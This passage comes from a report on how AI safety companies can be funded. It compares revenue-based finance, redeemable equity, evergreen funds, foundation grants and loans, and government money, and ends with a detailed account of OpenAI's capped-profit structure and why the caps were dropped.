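Redeemable equity costs much less than ordinary shares if the company becomes very valuable, but more if it does moderately well. If it isn't sold, the company growing at 30% would finish its payments early in year 9, and the investor would earn about 22% a year, which is within the 20–30% that Teten and Finney give as a common target. A founder who expects to build a modest, lasting business may therefore pay a lot to avoid a sale.

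The investor gets no vote under the Indie.vc contract but still has considerable power. The company may not pay dividends before the investment converts into shares. It also needs the investor's consent to borrow, unless the new lender agrees to be paid after the investor. If the company misses its payments two months in a row, or in three months out of twelve, the investor can demand the full repayment of three times the investment at once. The example company could then owe up to $3 million on an investment of $1 million. But it is unclear how easily an investor could enforce such terms. Teten and Finney quote an impact investor who says that courts have not tested many of these structures, and that in many countries nobody can force a board to make a redemption payment.

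Calm Company Fund, another US fund, tied its payments to the founders' earnings. Its *Shared Earnings Agreement* adds the founders' salaries to the company's net income, subtracts a threshold for each founder, and gives the investor a percentage of the rest. Suppose the example company has two founders with salaries of $150,000, a threshold of $150,000 each, and an investor entitled to 10%. In year 1 the founders' earnings are $600,000 before tax, the amount above the threshold is $300,000, and the investor gets $30,000. At 6% of revenue, it would have received $120,000. This formula takes less from a company that is still reinvesting, and the founders can't avoid the payments by raising their own salaries. But the investor has to wait longer for its money, and the two sides have more terms to dispute.

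Any of these contracts could also repay investors in a steward-owned company, whose owners may not sell control.

### What happened to the funds

Indie.vc backed nearly 40 companies before it closed in March 2021. Axios' *Venture capital platform Indie.vc is shutting down* (2021) reported that OATV, the venture firm that ran it, lost about 80% of its investors when it decided to focus its fourth fund on Indie.vc's model. That fund raised $25 million, down from $85 million for the previous one, and OATV could not raise a fifth.

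A young fund's returns are mostly on paper, and they rise when one of its companies sells new shares at a higher price. Indie.vc's companies sold new shares less often, so the fund's reported returns grew more slowly, even if the businesses were healthy. According to Axios, the fund's investors also disliked a contract that was partly debt and partly equity, because they keep the two in separate categories. Meanwhile, their other venture funds were producing companies worth over a billion dollars.

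Indie.vc has since returned as a separate fund, but it has given up the repayment model. According to its *Why Indie exists*, the fund now invests through ordinary shares or a SAFE (an agreement that gives the investor shares at a later funding round), with "No fancy terms, paybacks, or earn outs."

Calm Company Fund made its first investment in 2019. *Calm Company Fund* (Tringas, 2024), a review by the fund's founder, reports 77 investments after five years. Four of the companies had shut down, four had been sold with good results for their founders, and 12 were making shared-earnings payments. Investors in the first two funds had got back about half their money. Four shutdowns out of 77 is very low compared with the venture data, in which around half or more of deals lost money, but most of the companies had received their investment only a year or two earlier, and a small company that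 spends little can survive for years without growing. More companies than Tringas had expected were stuck at $20,000 to $50,000 in monthly revenue. Tringas also found the fund's contract too complicated for many cases, because an ownership stake that keeps changing is hard to value, and had moved most new deals to a SAFE with a profit-sharing agreement attached.

Four months later, the fund stopped making new investments. In *Calm Company Fund is taking a break*, Tringas (2024) concluded that the investment idea worked but the fund's own business did not. The fund managed about $20 million and set aside 10–15% of it, or $2–3 million, for running costs. Over ten years, that comes to $200,000–$300,000 a year, too little for the eight to ten people Tringas thought the work needed. A larger fund would have paid for them, but large institutions would not invest. At the end of 2024, Tringas announced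 in *Code & Concrete* that the fund would not return in its old form. Tringas blamed the lack of institutional money, a long lawsuit with a former partner in an events business, and the arrival of AI coding tools, which let founders build software with fewer staff and therefore less outside capital.

Both funds had trouble raising money themselves, which matters to founders because an investor that can't raise its next fund can't offer a second round. Large numbers of company failures don't seem to have caused either fund to close. ImpactAlpha's *Redeeming the exit*, an essay by an investor designing a new fund of this kind, names several funds that still use these contracts, including Capacity Capital and Howdy Partners. Howdy Partners also makes conventional venture deals. The essay reports encouraging early signs but gives no figures for returns.

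### Which companies take revenue-based finance

Companies that expect little revenue may be the most eager to share it with a financier. Once funded, a company also has a reason to move sales where the financier can't see them. The best evidence on both problems comes from small shops and other merchants in South Africa. *Revenue-Based Financing* (Russel, Shi and Clarke, 2023) uses more than 100 million transactions from a payment processor that offered its customers advances and deducted a fixed share of their later card sales.

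*Fintech and financial frictions* (Russel, Shi and Clarke, 2025) reports that eight months after taking an advance, merchants had 16% less revenue on the platform than similar merchants who had not taken one. This doesn't mean that the advances harmed them, because some of the missing revenue had moved to a rival processor that cut its prices. A system error made some new merchants wait six months for an offer instead of three. Those who took an advance after the longer wait went on to have 8% more revenue than earlier takers, probably because the financier had had more time to spot the weaker businesses.

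The researchers estimate that this selection of weaker businesses explains roughly 60% of the gap, though the estimate is imprecise. If merchants also hid a tenth of their revenue, the advances themselves raised sales by about 8% over three months.

Wu's *Innovation Meets Incentives* (2025) found a similar pattern at Micro Connect, which financed consumer brands and chains in China. Observable revenue fell soon after Micro Connect invested, and it had trouble recovering its money. Wu attributes this to hidden revenue and to brands moving resources away from the outlets that owed a share of their revenue.

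An AI testing company with six corporate customers would find it much harder to hide a sale than a shop that can take cash, especially if its financier can inspect the accounts, as Indie.vc's contract allows. But adverse selection could be at least as serious a problem as it is with shops. A financier can compare thousands of shops but may never have seen another AI evaluator, and it may suspect that a safety company is asking only because venture investors have turned it down.

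### Whether AI safety companies could qualify

Lighter Capital looks for at least $200,000 a year in growing, recurring revenue from a range of customers, with few cancellations, a gross margin above 50% and enough cash to last at least a year. The example company meets the revenue and margin thresholds. Whether it meets the other requirements depends on its contracts. Ten banks paying monthly for monitoring software would probably satisfy a lender, but two AI developers ordering a test for each model release probably would not.

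A share of revenue suits irregular work better than a fixed loan payment, since the company pays little in a month with few sales. It protects the company less well when a large customer leaves. If the example company lost the developer that provides half its revenue in year 1, its payment would fall from $120,000 to $60,000. But it would already be losing $300,000 that year before the payment, which would bring the loss to $360,000. A minimum payment would increase the loss and give an evaluator another reason not to upset its biggest customer.

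Redeemable equity is suited to faster-growing companies. Nowak Metro Finance Lab's *Alternative Equity* recommends it for companies with at least a year of accounts, growth above 50% a year and gross margins above 40%. The example company, growing at 30%, falls short. ImpactAlpha gives similar figures and considers the model a poor fit for companies with long development times or a few very uncertain outcomes. That would rule out a company that spends years on interpretability research before it has anything to sell.

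A safety company that also receives grants should settle in advance whether the grants count as revenue, or it may have to pay a financier 6% of money that a funder meant for research.

No AI safety company is publicly known to have used revenue-based financing or redeemable equity, though some may have done so privately, since companies rarely have to publish such contracts. White Circle, a Paris company whose software checks the inputs and outputs of its customers' AI models, sells a product that might one day suit a revenue-based lender. According to Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026), it has raised its money from investors, including people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lighter Capital, a revenue-based lender, advances at most $4 million in one round, and its example of a first round is $200,000, so a young company that needs $11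 million would need another source of funding.

The investors who know AI safety best also mostly offer funding other than revenue-based financing or redeemable equity. *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a directory for founders, lists venture funds such as Babuschkin Ventures and Menlo Ventures, which led a funding round for Goodfire. Metaplanet, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, also makes grants to projects that don't fit the venture model.

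## Evergreen funds, foundations and grants to companies

An evergreen fund has no fixed end date, so it never has to sell a healthy company just to meet a deadline. Its managers may still want the highest return they can find. Foundations and private donors can give a company money that it never has to repay. People call many of these sources patient capital, meaning money from investors who accept a long wait, a lower return or both. An investor who is willing to wait may not be willing to earn less.

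### How an evergreen fund works

Unlike a conventional venture fund, an evergreen fund can accept new money at any time and reinvest the proceeds of a sale in another company. Because its investors join and leave at different times, it has to estimate the value of its holdings regularly, and it uses the latest estimate to set the price they pay or receive.

Startup shares rarely trade, so an evergreen fund's estimate of what its holdings are worth can be badly wrong. Suppose a fund reports assets of $100 million, made up of $90 million in startups and $10 million in cash, but the startups would sell for only $72 million. An investor who owns a tenth of the fund asks to leave and receives $10 million for a stake worth $8.2 million. The remaining investors bear the $1.8 million loss, and the fund has no cash left to support its companies. Evergreen funds therefore usually limit withdrawals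 or require long notice. Some also pay their managers a share of the estimated gains before selling anything, which gives the managers a reason to estimate high.

Sequoia Capital, which co-led Irregular's funding round, got around part of this problem in 2021 by setting up an open-ended fund to hold shares in listed companies it had backed when they were young. The fund supplies money to smaller, fixed-term funds that invest in startups, and the proceeds return to it. Listed shares have a daily price and are easy to sell, so an investor can leave the fund without forcing the sale of a private company.

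A fund with only one investor doesn't need to set a fair price for others to join or leave. This would apply to Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's firm, if all the money is his. Metaplanet describes itself as evergreen and had backed more than 150 startups by 2023. Superscout, a directory of investors, lists several funds as raised by Metaplanet, including a "Metaplanet AI Fund I", though this is unconfirmed. A founder negotiating with Metaplanet should ask where the money would come from, because a separate fund could have an ordinary end date.

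Metaplanet also reports more than 50 successful exits since 2011, about one for every three companies it has backed. An evergreen fund still needs cash for new investments, and it usually gets it by selling its shares in companies.

### What the extra time is worth

A 10% shareholder would receive only about $700,000 from the example company's profits by the end of year 8, but an evergreen fund can keep collecting after that. If the company stops growing after year 8 but continues to distribute its annual profit of about $1.9 million, the fund would receive $188,000 a year and recover its $1 million during year 10. By the end of year 20 it would have received about $3 million. Even if its shares were then worthless, the fund would have earned about 10% a year before tax, not far below the 12% from selling in year 8.

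A founder who never wants to sell could reasonably make this offer to an evergreen fund. A ten-year fund that invested on its first day would have only $1.1 million from the investment when its term ended.

Waiting is less attractive to a manager who is counting on the shares rising in value. The table shows what the 10% stake would be worth if the fund held it until the end of year 15, assuming no dividends and a sale at twice revenue.

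| Growth after year 8 | Value of the stake | Annual return over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | $15.7 million | 20% |
| 10% a year | $4.9 million | 11% |
| None | $2.5 million | 6% |

If growth slows to 10%, the stake almost doubles in value between year 8 and year 15, but the annual return falls slightly. A manager who expects to earn 20% elsewhere will want to sell in year 8, even though no contract requires it.

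### Whether evergreen funds escape the power law

Removing a fund's deadline removes some of the pressure to find enormous winners, though supporters of evergreen funds sometimes claim it removes all of it. An evergreen manager doesn't have to raise a new fund every few years on the strength of paper gains, which OATV failed to do with Indie.vc's model. A fund that can support itself on dividends can also benefit from companies that do moderately well.

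But a fund that buys shares in startups will still make most of its profit from a few of them, however long it holds the shares. Suppose the example company's founders could pursue a larger market, with a 30% chance of a $100 million sale and a 70% chance of losing everything. A 10% stake would then be worth $3 million on average, compared with $2.5 million under the existing plan. A fund with 40 such stakes would do better on average if every company took the gamble, but each company's founders would have a 70% chance of losing their only company.

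An investor who wants the highest average return will favour the larger market, whether or not the fund has an end date. Even after it changed its structure, Sequoia backed Irregular at a price that only very fast growth could justify, though the funds it invests from still have end dates.

Investors who accept a lower return put less pressure on a company, though they may still want their money back soon. A donor might lend money for three years at 2% interest, while a fund that will wait 20 years might expect 25% a year. A founder should ask an investor what return they expect, how long they will wait for it, and what happens if the company turns down a good offer from a buyer.

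### Who invests in AI safety

Several investors specialise in AI safety or have a mission close to it, but their missions are a poor guide to how long they can wait for a return or how large it must be.

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, founded in 2019, that puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments. Its causes include AI governance, the welfare of AI systems and animal welfare. According to its profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective philanthropy, it gave around $30 million in grants in 2025. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, so profits from its investments can pay for more grants. This gives its managers a good reason to demand as much profit as any venture fund would, so it won't necessarily be a lenient shareholder.

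Halcyon combines a nonprofit with a venture fund. Its founder, Mike McCormick, left venture capital to work on AI safety and built the nonprofit first (Shaughnessy, 2025, *Mike McCormick*). A company that approaches Halcyon could therefore receive a grant from the nonprofit or an equity investment from the fund.

Juniper Ventures looks more like an ordinary venture firm, although it invests only in AI assurance. It launched its first fund in 2024 and has since been raising a second. Raising successive funds from outside investors is typical of the conventional model. DNV, a Norwegian company that sells testing and certification, has committed $2.5 million to the second fund and will presumably want its money back at some point. DNV may also value the early view the fund gives it of companies it could one day buy from, compete with or acquire.

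The Safe AI Fund, run by Ralston, invests $100,000 at a time. McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* reports that it uses a SAFE with a $10 million cap. This cap limits the valuation at which the money turns into shares, but not what the fund can earn. At a $10 million valuation, $100,000 buys about 1% of a company. If the example company sold for $25 million, that 1% would bring in $250,000, before any dilution. The sum is small, but the fund has the same interest in a very large sale as any other shareholder.

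Lionheart Ventures describes its aim as the wise development of transformative technologies. That could fit almost any kind of fund.

| Investor | Fund life | Source of money | Use of profits | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaplanet | Evergreen | Tallinn, and possibly others | New investments; it also funds non-commercial research | Evergreen venture firm |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No known end date | The nonprofit's own funds | The nonprofit's causes | Nonprofit investor |
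| Halcyon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear for the fund | Nonprofit with a venture fund |
| Juniper Ventures | Successive funds | Outside investors, including DNV | Probably paid to investors | Conventional venture firm |
| Lionheart Ventures | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Venture firm with a mission |
| Safe AI Fund | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Venture fund with standard terms |

Metaplanet is the only one of the six that calls itself evergreen, and none is known to have promised companies that it will accept a below-market return. Founders who choose one of these investors may get a shareholder who understands the work and tolerates a slow year, but that shareholder may still support a profitable sale.

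### Grants from Survival and Flourishing

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) is a public benefit corporation that gives money away, mostly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn. It makes non-dilutive grants to companies on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs the selection process.

In each round, evaluators estimate how much good an applicant could do with successive amounts of money. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the evaluators, to show how much of the budget to entrust to each. Software combines these figures into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust. The process tends to favour an applicant that one evaluator is excited about over one that they all find acceptable.

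SFF calls its approach "hits-based giving". It resembles venture capital in that the donor accepts many failures for a few great successes, but a grant can be a hit even if the company never finds a large market. An interpretability company with three customers might have a better chance with SFF than with a venture fund, if it can interest one evaluator.

SFF can recommend grants to companies in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. A company elsewhere, such as White Circle in Paris, would probably have to accept further legal restrictions or a stricter commitment to open-source development.

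A full SFF round takes six to eight months. Background checks on a company can add one to three months, so the money may arrive 7 to 11 months after the round opens. SFF also recommends faster "speculation grants" throughout the year, and most applicants for those hear back within about a month. Over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had already won a speculation grant, so most companies need to win one first to be considered in the main round.

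A recipient may spend the money only on the purpose stated in its award, unless SFC agrees in writing to a change. Many awards are for "general support" of the whole organisation, which leaves the founders almost free to decide how to spend the money. Others support a single project, and a company that found a better use for the money would have to ask SFC first. A recipient must also cover any claims against Tallinn or SFC that arise from its business.

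The conditions on intellectual property could matter more to a company that sells software. Under the rules for its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects recipients by default to release all intellectual property under open licences. It allows exceptions where publication would defeat the purpose, as with some designs that reveal tampering. If the example company built its $1 million product under the default rule, a rival could copy the code for free. The company could still sell installation, support and its staff's expertise, but its revenue would again grow only as fast as its staff. Openness is good for safety if it spreads useful tests, so the default rule is a fair condition for a grant, but it is a poor fit for founders whose plan depends on licence fees.

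In SFF's 2026 round, successful applicants could receive an investment instead of a grant, with the choice made case by case.

### Which companies received them

The largest confirmed grants to companies came from a special round in 2024 on hardware that could verify how people use advanced AI chips. Governments might need such hardware to check compliance with an agreement on AI. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) recommended $4.1 million, about $3 million of it for three companies and the rest for universities and nonprofits.

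The general round a year later was more than eight times as large but helped companies much less. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.3 million, and the three company grants from that round in the table below make up about 1% of that. It recommended more for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, than for those three grants combined.

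| Round | Company | Recommended grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 hardware round | Earendil, LLC | $1,342,000 | Two named projects |
| 2024 hardware round | Amodo Design Ltd. | $1,229,000 | General support |
| 2024 hardware round | TamperSec, Inc. | $461,000 | General support |
| 2025 general round | Ulyssean PBC | $186,000 | General support |
| 2025 general round | Augur LLC | $160,000 | General support |
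| 2025 general round | Seldon Labs, PBC | $53,000 | General support |

These are recommendations, and SFF warns that some may fall through for practical reasons. The table may also be incomplete, because a company's name doesn't always reveal its legal form. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) included $251,000 for Apollo Research's work, but Apollo doesn't belong in the table because the money was for its nonprofit host, Rethink Priorities, and Apollo had not yet become a company.

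A grant the size of Amodo Design's would pay for the example company's whole product. One the size of Ulyssean's would cover less than a fifth of it. The smaller grant would let founders who were saving their profits reach $1 million about four months earlier, but applying for it could take longer than that.

Companies can receive speculation grant awards before the main round ends. Ulyssean was awarded $170,000 of its $186,000 this way. Entrepreneur First, which invests in new founders, lists Ulyssean as a company founded in 2025 that builds software and hardware for AI data centres. For a company that young, $170,000 could pay for a first engineer or a prototype.

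Ulyssean used the grant alongside equity, as many technology companies do. In a recruitment notice published by Crowd Supply, a marketplace for electronics, it mentions angel investors (people who invest their own money in young companies) from Anthropic, Meta and DeepMind. The grant didn't fully meet the company's needs, and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) suggested another $260,000 for Ulyssean if other donors could add $15 million to the round. A grant lets founders sell shares later, perhaps at a better price, but they still need to sell them if they plan to grow faster than their revenue allows.

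### Loans and investments from foundations

Three donors paid for the 2024 hardware round. Tallinn gave $2.7 million, all of it to companies, while the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, gave $1 million, all of it to universities and other nonprofits, and Blake Borgeson supported both groups. Charity law may explain the split. A US charity can give money to a business, but it has to make sure the business spends it on a charitable purpose, and many charities prefer to avoid the paperwork.

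US law offers private foundations another way to support a company, the program-related investment. A private foundation must normally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, and it faces a tax penalty if it makes investments so risky that they endanger its charitable work. A program-related investment is exempt from the penalty and counts towards the 5%. It can be a loan, a guarantee or a purchase of shares, as long as it meets three conditions:

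- Its primary purpose is charitable.
- Producing income or a rise in value is not a significant purpose.
- It is not meant to influence legislation or elections.

The investment may still make a profit. One test is whether an investor who cared only about profit would have accepted the same terms. The US Treasury's regulations give the example of a foundation that buys shares in a company developing a vaccine for poor countries, after the company has promised to sell it there at an affordable price and to publish its research. An AI safety company could make similar promises, such as publishing its test methods and giving regulators free access to them. A test for whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon would probably be easier to defend as charitable than software that prevents banks' chatbots from embarrassing them.

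Suppose a foundation lends the example company $1 million for eight years at 2% interest. The company pays $20,000 in interest a year, or $160,000 in all, and then repays the loan from its accumulated profits. The revenue-based advance in the earlier example would have cost it $600,000. The owners keep all their shares and can refuse any offer to buy the company. When the company repays the loan, the foundation must add the $1 million to the amount it is required to pay out, so the money can support another company.

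One drawback is the overhead, because the foundation must obtain regular reports on how the company uses the money and both sides will need lawyers who know the rules. For a loan of $100,000, the legal fees could exceed the interest saved. The company also has to keep serving the charitable purpose, which might be uncomfortable if its best customers want something else, but is an attraction for a founder who worries about drifting away from safety.

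No AI safety company is publicly known to have received a program-related investment. SFC's grants don't count because SFC is a company and asks for no repayment, and Macroscopic doesn't count because it is Swiss. The lack of known cases is surprising, since the legal form suits a profitable testing company well. Foundations may find it simpler to give grants to the many AI safety nonprofits.

### Government grants and contracts

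A government agency can pay a safety company through a contract or a grant. Under a contract, the agency buys something it wants, such as a test of a particular model, and the company earns ordinary revenue. Under a grant, the agency contributes to the cost of a project the company proposes, normally without taking shares.

A grant can leave a small company short of cash, because agencies often pay only part of a project's cost, and pay it after the company has spent the money. Suppose an agency agrees to cover 70% of the example company's $1 million product, which takes a year to build, and refunds each quarter's spending three months later. The company's own share is $300,000, equal to its year 1 profit. But in the first quarter it spends $250,000 and earns only $75,000 in profit, so it is $175,000 short. It stays that far short until the last refund arrives, three months after the work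 ends, so without savings it would have to borrow to accept the grant.

AE Studio comes close to being a confirmed case of a company with government funding. It has an "Awardable" label in the US, and the UK AI Security Institute supports its foundation, but there is no record of a government paying the company itself. The institute's largest alignment grants would pay for the example company's product if a company could win one.

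Government money depends less on AI developers' budgets than most other income a safety company can earn, which makes it valuable to an evaluator that wants to publish unwelcome results. But a new minister can cancel a programme or change its priorities, and a company that has hired staff for a three-year project may find that only the first year's funding is secure.

### Money from Anthropic's listing

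Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could greatly increase the money available for donations. It allows early investors and employees to sell their shares, though shareholders usually have to wait some months after a listing. Money from any new shares goes to Anthropic, so AI safety philanthropy gains only if existing shareholders donate their shares or the proceeds from selling them to that cause.

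No new fund for AI safety companies is publicly known to have come from the listing so far, but existing funders have been preparing for one or more large gifts. EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive and worries that the field has too few organisations to use it well. The new fund will make quick, early grants and tolerate failure. This would suit a young company, but the fund's stated priorities are research, governance and building the field, so nonprofits may receive most of the money.

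The essay *Don't default to nonprofit* draws a different conclusion from the same expected wealth. It argues that AI safety has money today because people such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, built companies, and that today's founders could fund the next generation of organisations. A few founders could, but this is an argument for building very large companies, and so for venture capital. The owners of the example company could give away some of their $1.9 million profit in year 8, but they would need a company closer to Facebook's size to support a whole field.

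New donors could also own shares in the AI companies that their grantees evaluate. Macroscopic, for example, invested in Anthropic's first two major funding rounds (Series A and Series B). A donor who still holds such shares would lose money if an evaluator found a serious fault in Anthropic's models and the share price fell. Although most donors who care about safety would probably want to know about the fault, an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models and depends on grants from Anthropic's shareholders has much the same problem as one that Anthropic pays directly. The evaluator could ask donors to sell the shares before giving, or to commit several years' money in advance so that no single report can affect the next payment.

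## Capped returns and OpenAI's capped-profit company

Return caps are standard in revenue-based contracts, but founders can also cap the returns on shares, as OpenAI did in 2019. OpenAI is the largest test of this approach, although it is an AI developer rather than an AI safety company.

### The argument for a cap

The case for capping returns, as Gad Weiss (2026) explains it in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, is that most investors and employees will give up some money to protect other people, but only up to a point. If the possible gain is large enough, they may ignore a danger they would otherwise take seriously. A cap is meant to keep the gain below that level while leaving enough to attract money.

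The example company's gamble on a larger market has a 30% chance of leading to a $100 million sale and otherwise fails. The gamble is worth $3 million on average to the investor who paid $1 million, compared with $2.5 million from the current plan. A cap of five times the investment reduces the gamble's average value to $1.5 million, so the investor would rather keep the current plan. Any cap below about 8.3 times the investment has the same effect.

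Showing that a capped return still attracts investors is harder. A conventional venture fund that loses half its companies needs almost nine times its money from the rest, so a cap of 8.3 times on every company would keep it from reaching its usual target. A cap low enough to change the investor's mind in this example is therefore too low for a conventional fund. A founder who wants an effective cap needs investors with lower targets, or a company attractive enough that investors will accept unusual terms.

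### OpenAI's 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab that aimed to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit everyone. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion.

To raise money, OpenAI set up a company controlled by its nonprofit. Each investor and employee could receive payouts up to a cap, and the nonprofit would own everything above the caps. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019).

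TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. The first round raised over $100 million, so its investors could collect more than $10 billion in total before any returns above their caps went to the nonprofit. In the venture data Levine published, only about 4% of financings returned ten times the investment or more. A cap of 100 times would therefore make no difference to an ordinary successful startup. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought possible.

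OpenAI had other protections besides the cap. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Investors also signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if this cost them their whole investment. Because these rules applied together, it is hard to tell whether the cap itself changed anyone's behaviour.

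The caps for later investors are less certain. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Weiss cites a rumour that Microsoft's cap was 20 times its investment. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* explains that OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the figure in "single digits" in 2021. It also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this increase. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so an investor who holds on for a long time might never reach it.

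### Why OpenAI gave up the caps

By the end of 2024, OpenAI wanted to raise far more than $10 billion. It wrote that investors putting in such large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" and proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The first version of the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, states that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported on the EA Forum that SoftBank, for example, had invested $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

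In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman also argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many. If competition does hold down OpenAI's profits, as it may well, investors will rarely reach their caps and would lose little by keeping them. But investors insisted on a change, which suggests that some expected to reach their caps, especially anyone with a single-digit cap. Weiss makes a similar point against critics who had thought the caps too high to matter.

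Investors may have disliked the structure's complexity, or the nonprofit's power over their money, rather than the caps. OpenAI's lawyers complained that the structure didn't offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which is a different objection from a limit on returns. But when OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control after all, while still planning to remove the caps (Fortune, 2025), SoftBank's finance chief said that nothing had really changed from SoftBank's point of view. At least one very large investor could therefore accept nonprofit control, in some form, once it had the prospect of ordinary shares.

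### What critics and the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where its nonprofit is registered, had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they oversee charities. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts urged them to block it in an open letter called *Not for Private Gain*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists the six safeguards the signatories wanted to protect. These included the caps, the nonprofit's legal duty to the public, and its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

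After OpenAI revised its plan, however, the critics' next letter set the caps aside and focused on keeping the mission legally enforceable. They explained that they still thought the caps were important.

In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object. The main commitments appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

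- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the nonprofit's approval to sell itself or change its mission, and California's attorney general must have 21 days' notice before the nonprofit gives it.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board.

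The agreements also limit what the company's directors may consider when they decide safety questions. Neither agreement mentions a cap on returns. The attorneys general did look at the price, since Delaware hired a financial adviser and California made its agreement conditional on terms financially fair to the nonprofit. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. The campaigner Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

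### What the nonprofit received instead

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the ownership stakes in the company when its restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. They all own the same kind of ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

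The nonprofit exchanged its claim on all returns above the caps for a fixed share of total returns. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much the company eventually earns. OpenAI never published all its caps, but suppose they came to $500 billion in total. If the company paid its owners $600 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get $100 billion under the old caps, compared with $156 billion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $1.5 trillion under the caps and $520 billion from the stake. The break-even point is about $676 billion, or 1.35 times the total of the caps. This comparison leaves out a smaller, capped stake that the nonprofit also held under the old structure, and any new shares that dilute its 26%.

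So the nonprofit gave up most of what it would gain from an extraordinary success, but it would gain more from a moderate one. It can also use its money sooner. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. The warrant restores part of the old claim on extraordinary profits, but outsiders can't tell how much, because OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant". Shortly before the deal closed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about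 the OpenAI restructure*.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, challenged its move to a for-profit business in court. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit company. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its original promises. It did remove a threat to the new structure, though Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

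### When a cap turns an investor against safety

OpenAI's case shows that caps can cost a company money. Weiss also doubts that caps make investors more careful, and gives an example of one that makes them less careful.

Two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million, and each can veto decisions about safety. The managers propose a safety feature that has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because the feature costs more than it saves. The company gains $5 million on average, so an uncapped half-owner gains $2.5 million and votes in favour. The table gives the payouts for a half-owner with a cap.

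| Cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if the value falls to $90 million | Payout if it rises to $120 million | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | –$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

Under the $50 million cap, the investor bears half of any loss but gets none of the gain, and so has a financial reason to veto the feature even though it is good for the public and for the company as a whole. The $500 million cap is too high to matter. Under the $5 million cap, the investor gets the same amount either way and might support the feature out of mild concern for other people.

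The objection is sound, but it applies to a narrower range of caps than the table may suggest. In this example, the investor loses on average only if the cap is between $45 million and $55 million, which is within 10% of the stake's current value. A bet with a larger possible loss would widen the range.

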